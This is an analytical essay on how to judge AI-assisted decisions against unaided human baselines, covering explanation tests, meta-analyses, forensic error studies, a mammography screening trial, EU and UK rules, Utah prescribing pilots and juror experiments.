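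The researchers tried the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. They compared two tools that make heatmaps of the parts of an image that mattered to the model. Ablation CAM removes parts of the model in turn and records the effect, while Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns in the model's internal activity. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better and were more faithful. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable.

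Scoring plausibility and fidelity separately can also reveal problems like the film model's in medical classifiers. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlighted this information would score low on plausibility but high on fidelity. A hospital that sees these scores should distrust the classifier rather than the explanation tool.

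But the order of the tests could hide such a problem. Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, so that clinicians spend time only on explanations that pass all three. An explanation that exposed the flawed classifier would fail on plausibility before anyone checked its fidelity. It would be safer to test fidelity before plausibility, and to treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model. The framework leaves developers to set and justify their own pass marks for each use.

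To test whether an explanation is useful, Lago and colleagues suggest having clinicians do a task with and without it, to see whether it makes them faster or more accurate. But if the clinicians see the AI's answer both times, a heatmap could pass this test even if they would have done better with no AI at all.

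## Unaided human decisions as the baseline for AI-assisted ones

Researchers can tell whether AI help improves people's decisions only if they also test people without it. A sound experiment compares four conditions on the same or comparable cases: people alone, the AI alone, people who see the AI's answer, and people who see both its answer and its explanation. The difference between the last two conditions is the effect of the explanation. Comparing either of them with people alone shows whether the help improved people's decisions, and comparing either with the AI alone shows whether involving a person led to better decisions than the AI made by itself.

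Suppose the bank's officers judge 70% of test applications correctly on their own, the model judges 80% correctly, and officers who see the model's score and reasons judge 76% correctly. Officers with the model are then 6 points more accurate than officers alone, but 4 points less accurate than the model alone. The gain matters more to the bank if the law requires an officer to make the final decision, and the shortfall matters more if the bank may use the model alone. If the bank's most experienced officers judge 85% correctly without help, replacing them with ordinary officers who use the model would lower accuracy by 9 points.

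The 76% doesn't show that the reasons helped, because officers who saw only the score might have done equally well. It doesn't even show that officers knew when to trust the model, because an officer who followed it on a random 60% of applications and decided alone on the rest would also reach 76% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70%).

To be more accurate than the model, officers have to notice some of its mistakes. If their 30% error rate is independent of the model's 20%, both are wrong on 6% of applications (0.3 × 0.2), and someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on 94%. But if the officers also misjudge every application that the model misjudges, choosing between the two answers can't yield more than 80% accuracy.

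### What experiments have found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. To pool different kinds of scores, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

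In October 2026, the same researchers published a new analysis limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The two analyses share almost no studies but reached similar results.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with people alone (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
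| Pair compared with the better of the two (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the comparison with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |

On average, people performed better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis came from an experiment that also tested the AI alone, so most of the experiments don't show whether combining the two was worthwhile. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean the published average is too high.

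The averages combine cases with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs did better than either people or the AI alone when people were the stronger partner (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it.

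Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The two examples fit this idea but don't test it. People could have reached 69% on hotel reviews by following the AI on a random 78% of cases. But the bird-watchers must have chosen well between their own answers and the AI's, because picking at random between answers that are 81% and 73% accurate can't give 90% accuracy.

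Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI pairs had a larger advantage over people alone when the AI gave explanations. This might be because generative AI can write out an argument instead of listing influential factors. But the finding comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also call it exploratory because they tested many differences between experiments without correcting for the number of tests.

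*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used law-school admission questions, of which the AI model alone answered 60% correctly. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%. The second group outscored the model because they accepted 89.2% of its right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. A written argument doesn't reliably have this effect, since participants in a study by Fernandes and colleagues answered similar questions and gained nothing from a summary of the AI's reasoning.

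### The same score with different errors

How much people and AI can gain from each other depends on which cases each gets wrong, and average accuracy doesn't show this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people should find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of one original and three close variants. Four people answered each original, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar average, at 91.2% across all the questions.

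People and models tend to fail on different kinds of question. On the initial set of 315 originals, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). Models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but was among the models' weakest categories.

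The human and model percentages are not comparable. The models' figures cover only the 136 originals that passed the researchers' checks, and the researchers had chosen every candidate because at least one model failed it. People also had to work without calculators. But the order of difficulty was the same across all 315 for the five models used to choose the questions, so the reversal isn't just a result of which questions passed the checks.

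A bank could use such a difference. If its officers make arithmetic mistakes while its model misreads scanned payslips, each could catch errors that the other misses. If the bank instead replaced the officers with an equally accurate model, it would make the same number of wrong decisions, but about different applicants.

Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency by asking every question six times. Suppose a model gets five of its six answers right. Its accuracy on a single try is 83%, but if someone draws four of the six answers at random, the chance that all four are right is only a third:

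C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5 / 15 = 1/3

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Multiplying this chance across a family's four questions gives the chance of 16 right answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%.

Nobody gave people the repeated test, so these scores don't show that models are less consistent than people. If a person had an independent 9.2% chance of a slip on each question, they would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. Real slips probably cluster on certain questions, which would raise that figure, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

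### How much an explanation could add

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be poor, or people may already have known everything it could tell them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to distinguish these. They imagine an ideal user, who knows how every detail of a case affects the probability of each outcome and always takes the best action. They then define three quantities, which amount to the following:

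Theoretical value = R_file − R_prior

Value beyond what people know = R_file − R_people

Behavioural value = B_with − B_without

R is the ideal user's expected score. R_prior is that score when the user knows only how common each outcome is, R_file when the user sees the whole case, and R_people when the user sees only what people decided without the explanation. B is the average score of real people, with or without the explanation.

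Suppose 60% of the applicants in a test repaid their loans. Someone who knew only this would approve everyone and score 60%. If the ideal user would score 85% using the files, the theoretical value is 25 points. If the ideal user would score 75% using only the officers' decisions, those decisions already account for 15 of the 25 points, which leaves 10 that explanations could help with. A measured improvement of 3 points would be a fairly small part of those 10.

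The ideal user gains nothing from the explanation, because software computes it from the file and the model's prediction, and the ideal user has already extracted everything useful from both. An explanation can help only people who fail to use all the information they have. Researchers can therefore have people do a task without explanations to estimate whether explanations could help, before they design any.

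Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so explanations had much room to improve them. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as influential raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's own decisions, and the measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

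This account fits both results, but Guo and colleagues applied it after the results were known, so it still needs testing on new experiments. The ideal user's score is also hard to estimate. If every review is unique, a computer can match each one to its recorded answer and seem to predict perfectly. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar cases and checking the results on cases they set aside. Even so, their rounded figures for hotel reviews imply that an ideal user would identify nearly every fake, which seems optimistic.

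The hotel experiment also included, as a placebo, heatmaps that highlighted words at random, and these raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlighting reveals nothing about the model's reasons, so much of the real heatmaps' benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading. The real heatmaps' 3-point advantage over the random ones could be chance, since the ranges of uncertainty overlap (7 to 13 points for real heatmaps, 3 to 10 for random).

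### A parole experiment and its uneven arms

A November 2026 experiment shows how easily a difference between the arms can mislead. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right exactly half the time, and generated the bias charts at random.

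| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap to expect from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Neither the AI nor the charts changed people's accuracy significantly, even though the AI itself was no more accurate than chance. The paper's main claim is that the charts made people fairer, because the gaps in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women shrank.

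But the gap would have shrunk anyway. Daish and colleagues measured its size for each participant and ignored its direction, so chance differences don't cancel out. Someone who decides eight cases judges only four candidates of each race, so one extra mistake changes their accuracy for that race by 25 percentage points, compared with about 6 for someone who decides 32 cases. The last row of the table gives the average gap for people who are right 60% of the time regardless of race, and it falls much as the measured gap does. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of cases, but this calculation suggests otherwise.

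The improvement in denials is doubtful too. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right in more than half of their cases must have been right in more than half of their denials. It is therefore odd that people working alone averaged 60.2% overall but only 45.3% on denials. One possible reason is that the researchers scored participants who denied nobody parole as zero, and denying nobody would be more common with eight cases than with 32. Giving every arm the same number of cases would have avoided both problems.

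### Who the unaided people are

The result of even a well-designed comparison depends on who the unaided people are and how hard they try. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2024 tested doctors, students and people recruited online for small payments. Incentives and attention checks also varied between studies. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. A hospital should therefore be wary of applying results from one group to another, and the parole experiment is poor evidence about experienced parole boards.

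Published human baselines often leave out details readers need to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports for 101 benchmarks that test AI on images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of these stated a time limit. A model that beats people who had ten seconds per picture might not beat people who had more time.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers with no human baseline should explain why. These rules would make a weak baseline easier to spot, though they don't set a minimum quality.

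The human baseline also depends on how researchers ask for a decision. NIST points out that people are usually bad at saying outright whether someone is lying, but can do better on tasks that reveal their judgment indirectly. An AI lie detector might therefore be more accurate than people's explicit answers without exceeding their underlying ability to detect lies.

Some researchers save time by having a language model stand in for people, as Guo and colleagues did in another of their tests. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to distrust this. In a task of telling AI-written texts from human ones, a language model simulating a participant was right 76.4% of the time given ordinary explanations, while real people given such explanations did little better than chance. People reached 63.8% only when the researchers trained the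 explanations on real people's decisions. A bank that tested its software on simulated officers could badly overestimate how much the explanations would help real ones.

The recorded answers may also be wrong. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 question families that people had found easy enough, because they had problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers. In medicine, the recorded answer is often the opinion of a panel of specialists. If the panel misjudges 5% of scans, a radiologist who judges every scan correctly will score only 95%, while a model that has learned to copy the panel's mistakes could score 100%. For parole, the record misses people who reoffended without getting caught.

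A bank also doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it tests its loan officers and the model only on approved loans, it can't tell how accurate either is for the applicants its officers refused. The model's apparent advantage might be larger or smaller for those applicants, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

### Measuring examiners whose reasoning nobody can inspect

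Forensic fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a known person's print and judge whether the same finger made both. Much of the skill is perceptual, so asking examiners how they decide is not a good test of whether they decide correctly. Researchers instead run what the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs calls a black box study, which measures the accuracy of examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them.

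*Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* describes the usual design of these studies. Researchers assemble pairs of samples and know which pairs share a source, but the examiners don't. The researchers can measure accuracy, whether an examiner gives the same answer on another occasion, and whether other examiners agree. They could give an AI system the same test, because it doesn't require examiners or the system to explain their answers.

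In 2011, the FBI and the non-profit Noblis published the first large study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. According to the Office of Justice Programs, examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs from different people (false positives) and wrongly ruled one out for 7.5% of the pairs from the same person (false negatives). A computer program that made each error 3.8% of the time would be as accurate as the examiners on a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. But it would make 38 times as many false matches, so a court would have good reason to prefer the examiners.

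An average error rate can also misrepresent individual examiners. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports on 173 examiners who made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. For bullets, the estimated false positive rate was 0.656%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.305% to 1.42%. But about four-fifths of the examiners made no false positive or false negative errors on bullets, and a few made most of the errors. The average therefore gives a defendant little information about the examiner in their case.

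Fingerprint examiners sometimes disagree because they require different amounts of evidence to call a match. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the variation between examiners to these implicit personal thresholds. Two examiners could see the same degree of similarity and only one of them call it a match. An examiner with a stricter threshold makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones. If a computer program gives each pair of prints a similarity score, researchers can set its threshold so that it makes false matches as rarely as the examiners do, and then compare how many true matches the program and the examiners miss.

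Unanswered questions can distort error rates too. Suppose an examiner receives 100 pairs, answers 80 and gets 2 wrong, for an error rate of 2.5%. If the examiner skipped the 20 hardest pairs and would have misjudged 6 of them, the rate for the whole set would be 8%. An AI system that has to answer every question would look worse than this examiner even if it got only 5 of the 100 pairs wrong.

Good baselines also go out of date. Examiners often compare a mark with prints found by an automated search of an FBI database, so even their "unaided" performance depends partly on software. That database grew from 580 million distinct fingers at the time of the original 2011 study to 1.28 billion, according to Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022). A search of a larger database is more likely to find a stranger's print that closely resembles the mark, so examiners may now face harder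 comparisons. This was one reason for a new study in 2022, in which 156 examiners each received 100 pairs, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026). A police force that judged a new matching program against the 2011 error rates might be using a standard that today's examiners no longer meet.

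## Whether AI-assisted work should meet a higher bar

A bank that has measured how well its loan officers decide with and without AI still has to choose how good the assisted decisions must be. NIST raised this question and left it open. Suppose officers working alone misjudge 4% of applications. The bank could set at least four bars for officers who use AI.

| Bar | What the bank asks of assisted officers | Highest error rate allowed |
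|---|---|---|
| No worse, within a margin | Errors at most a fifth more common than without AI | 4.8% |
| Equal | No more errors than without AI | 4% |
| Better by a set amount | Half as many errors as without AI | 2% |
| Equal, with extra duties | No more errors, plus explanations or checks that unaided officers don't face | 4% |

The figures of a fifth and a half are only examples. Allowing a margin makes sense if AI brings some other benefit, such as faster decisions, that is worth a small risk of extra errors, though it can look like an excuse for worse work. Most of the argument about a double standard concerns extra duties, which a system could meet or fail to meet whether it makes as many mistakes as people do or half as many.

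### A screening trial that allowed a margin

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to test whether a new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of one such trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI.

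Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Because the software saved radiologists' time, it could be worth using even if it did not reduce these cancers. The researchers mainly wanted to rule out an increase of 20% or more. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without:

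1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed.

Standard screening left 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the margin allowed about 35 more with AI. The best estimate is that AI reduced the number by 21, but the data are consistent with anything from 62 fewer to 32 more. The same results would have failed with a margin of 10%. Statistics can't determine how many extra missed cancers would be tolerable in return for saving radiologists' time, so someone had to make that judgment when setting the margin.

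The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range for the ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%, treating the best estimate as an established effect. Gommers and colleagues claim only non-inferiority on this outcome.

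AI did improve sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. Going by these figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase roughly seven times as large as the fall in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next round, and others may have been harmless. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

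The human baseline in this trial was demanding because two radiologists read each mammogram. A clinic where only one does so would be comparing the software with a different standard. The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. On past mammograms, version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but it did no better on interval cancers. Developers can update software faster than anyone can run a trial of this length, so a hospital has to decide how far an old result applies to a new version. Tests on stored images are quicker, but they don't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

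### A right to an explanation, but only with AI

The EU's AI Act contains an extra duty of explanation, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A person who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article could help a refused loan applicant, because systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

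If an officer refused her without using AI, Article 86 would give her no right to an explanation. However, other laws often require officials to give reasons. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. For an official who already does this, the article adds little except a duty to explain what the AI contributed. It adds more for a private company that would not otherwise have to explain its decisions.

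The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has priority. Smith (2025) points out in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that the GDPR protects only against decisions "based solely on automated processing". On this reading, the applicant would use the GDPR if the model refused her by itself, and Article 86 if an officer refused her after seeing its score.

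It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. A 2026 amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the amended timetable, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only part of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since August 2026. The postponed part, though, includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

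### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a standard based on results. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government's draft principles say that any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. A bank that took the same approach would compare its model with an officer who had read the whole file carefully. The model might then fail, even if it would pass when compared with the officers' actual record.

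The act lets ministers ask for more than equivalence, but the government proposes not to in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation on the draft. It argues that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and that draft United Nations rules use that standard too. It also expects a higher bar to delay the vehicles and the safety benefits they could bring. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported equivalence and 39% opposed it. Some critics considered equivalence unambitious for machines that have better sensors and don't get tired. The department also cites a report by DG Cities, which found that a higher bar could significantly increase public support. This matters for the government's own safety argument, since safe vehicles prevent few collisions if people refuse to use them.

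Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because there will be too few self-driving vehicles on British roads for statistically meaningful results in the short to medium term. Collision figures also become available too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This seems likely, but a vehicle might anticipate hazards well in every test and still fail in a way no careful driver would. The department warns in the consultation that automated vehicles may introduce different risks.

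The ten draft principles leave out explainability because the department thinks other rules should deal with it. The vehicle has to match a good driver's results, but the draft UN rules would also require its manufacturer to monitor vehicles in service and submit a structured safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence. Human drivers don't have to do anything similar to get a licence.

### Temporary supervision in Utah

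Extra checks on AI-assisted work can be temporary. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments for adults and does not handle severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which physician supervision decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has a similar design. Physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250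 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

A trainee doctor's prescriptions often get this scrutiny, though an experienced doctor's routine ones don't. Treating a new system like a trainee is not obviously a double standard, since neither has a record yet. Continuing the supervision would be less fair once the system had a long record as good as an experienced doctor's.

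The early stages can catch only fairly common errors. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous choice for one patient in 200. The chance that it makes none in the first 100 patients is:

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the reviewers would more likely than not see no such error in the first stage. Over 500 patients, the chance of seeing none falls to about 8%, assuming that they would recognise one.

The published results also lack a human baseline. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, but cautions that the sample was small and the data came from the company's own physicians. Nobody can tell whether 91% is good without knowing how often two doctors agree about the same patients. If two doctors also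 disagree in 9% of cases, the AI might be as reliable as either of them.

Utah's approval may not be enough. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration as a medical device.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can ask for checks that don't depend on anyone's judgment of each step. An author can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can verify it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code, which papers by people seldom include. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

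A reader still has to confirm that the code proves what the paper is about. According to a passage of the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, about 38 of 290 results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. The post adds that OpenAI never said otherwise. Checking that two statements match is much less work than checking a long proof, but readers can easily skip it when a paper comes with a file marked as verified.

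Mathematicians can accept a theorem with a verified proof even if they don't know how the model found the proof, because the proof is sufficient justification by itself. Babic and colleagues want this kind of justification for decisions in general. Few other fields have anything as conclusive; a bank, for example, can't verify by computer that it was right to refuse an applicant.

The extra duty to supply Lean code may not remain specific to AI-assisted proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. As this gets easier, journals will find it harder to justify asking for Lean code only when a machine found the proof, and could reasonably ask everyone for it.

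### How mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI

Juries could set a standard for people who use AI even where legislators have not. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

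| Information about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| None | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Using AI did not by itself increase the blame, and the defence seems to have done slightly better when the AI made the same mistake. The radiologist fared much worse after overruling an AI that was right.

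The order of work also affects how people judge a radiologist's mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 participants considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. An independent first reading might make radiologists more accurate, but this experiment can't show that, because the radiologist was wrong in both versions. Participants may simply have given credit for extra effort.

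Juries also see an unrepresentative set of disagreements. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed, and an AI flags 18 of them along with 50 clear scans. A perfect radiologist would overrule 50 of the AI's 68 flags. None of those correct decisions would lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed, but dismissing any of the 18 real bleeds might. If jurors punish radiologists for disagreeing with the AI in those cases, radiologists have a reason to order more tests whenever it flags something. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warns that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up care, and everyone pays for it.

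The experiments suggest that telling a jury only that a radiologist used AI could mislead it. Jurors were more lenient when they also learned the AI's error rates. Michael Bernstein, the lead author of the first study, attributes this to people's tendency to assume that AI is always right. Real jurors would hear much more evidence than these participants, including experts for both sides, so the percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts. But hospitals and their lawyers may adjust to the penalty they expect long before a case reaches a verdict.

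### Reasons to ask for more than equal results

A model that many lenders share can repeat the same error across a whole country, so all of them may reject an applicant it misjudges. A bank that compares total error rates would miss this difference, even if scale only raises the stakes, as Zerilli and colleagues hold. However, a shared fault is easier to correct once someone finds it.

Over-reliance is another concern. Lack and colleagues discuss the idea that an authority's judgment can replace a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. If officers treat the model this way, they no longer provide an independent check. Lack and colleagues also note that people learn how much to trust a washing machine's predicted finishing time by seeing when it finishes. Loan officers can't learn this way from the applicants they refuse, because they never see whether those applicants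 would have repaid.

Over-reliance on AI is not necessarily a reason to demand better results from AI-assisted work, because trials of people and AI together, such as MASAI, already count the errors people make by trusting the AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. A trial might still miss harm that develops slowly, such as officers losing the ability to judge applications alone, so an institution should keep testing after it adopts a system.

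It can also be unclear who is responsible for an error. Smith describes a "many hands" problem in automated public services: government bodies and private suppliers each make some of the decisions about a system, and trade secrets can shield the suppliers' products from scrutiny. Medical law has traditionally held clinicians liable, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that AI complicates this because the clinician shares the decision with a system that others built. If each party expects another to be held liable for mistakes, none has a strong incentive to prevent them. Demanding fewer errors before adoption would partly make up for this weak incentive, but a law that clearly assigned liability would address it more directly and would still apply after the system was adopted.

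The ease of checking a model is probably a better reason for extra duties. Since a bank can rerun a model but not a human officer, it needs a good reason to skip an easy check that would catch serious errors, even if the model already makes fewer mistakes than people. This doesn't justify demanding explanations that are hard to produce and may misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

### What waiting costs

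A higher bar can do harm by keeping a useful system out of use. Suppose the bank and its competitors make one million lending decisions a year. Officers alone get 4% wrong, or 40,000, while officers with the current model get 3.5% wrong, or 35,000. A regulator insists on 2%, and developers will have a system that good in three years. Until then, the rule leads to:

3 × (40,000 − 35,000) = 15,000 extra errors

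After three years, lenders switch to the better system whether or not they used the current one, so nothing makes up for those errors.

The Department for Transport reasons this way about self-driving vehicles. It cites research by the company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. If the vehicles achieved a similar reduction in Britain, delaying them would allow many serious-injury crashes that they could have prevented. But the department acknowledges that these results come from one operator and may not apply to others or to British roads.

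Fairly small changes to some of the loan calculation's assumptions would reverse its result. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Waiting causes less harm if |
|---|---|
| Assisted officers get 3.5% wrong in practice | The true figure is above 4% |
| Errors do equal harm with and without AI | Assisted errors are on average over 14% more harmful |
| The 2% system arrives at the same time either way | Using the current model delays it by more than a year |
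| The model's error rate stays stable | Each year brings more than about a 4.3% chance of a fault that raises it to 15% for that year |

The 14% comes from dividing 40,000 by 35,000. Assisted errors could be more harmful if, for example, every lender refused the same people. The third row follows because each extra year with the current model instead of the better one adds 15,000 errors, the same number that early adoption prevented. This delay could happen if lenders signed long contracts or if developers lost the incentive to improve a product that was already selling. The last row shows how a shared model's average can hide a rare disaster. A 5% annual chance of such a fault would raise the expected error rate to 4.075%, slightly worse than officers alone.

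Lenders could test the first assumption fairly quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 4% and 3.5% at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 23,000 decisions with AI and 23,000 without. At a million decisions a year, that would take less than three weeks. Learning which decisions were wrong would take much longer, because borrowers may default years later.

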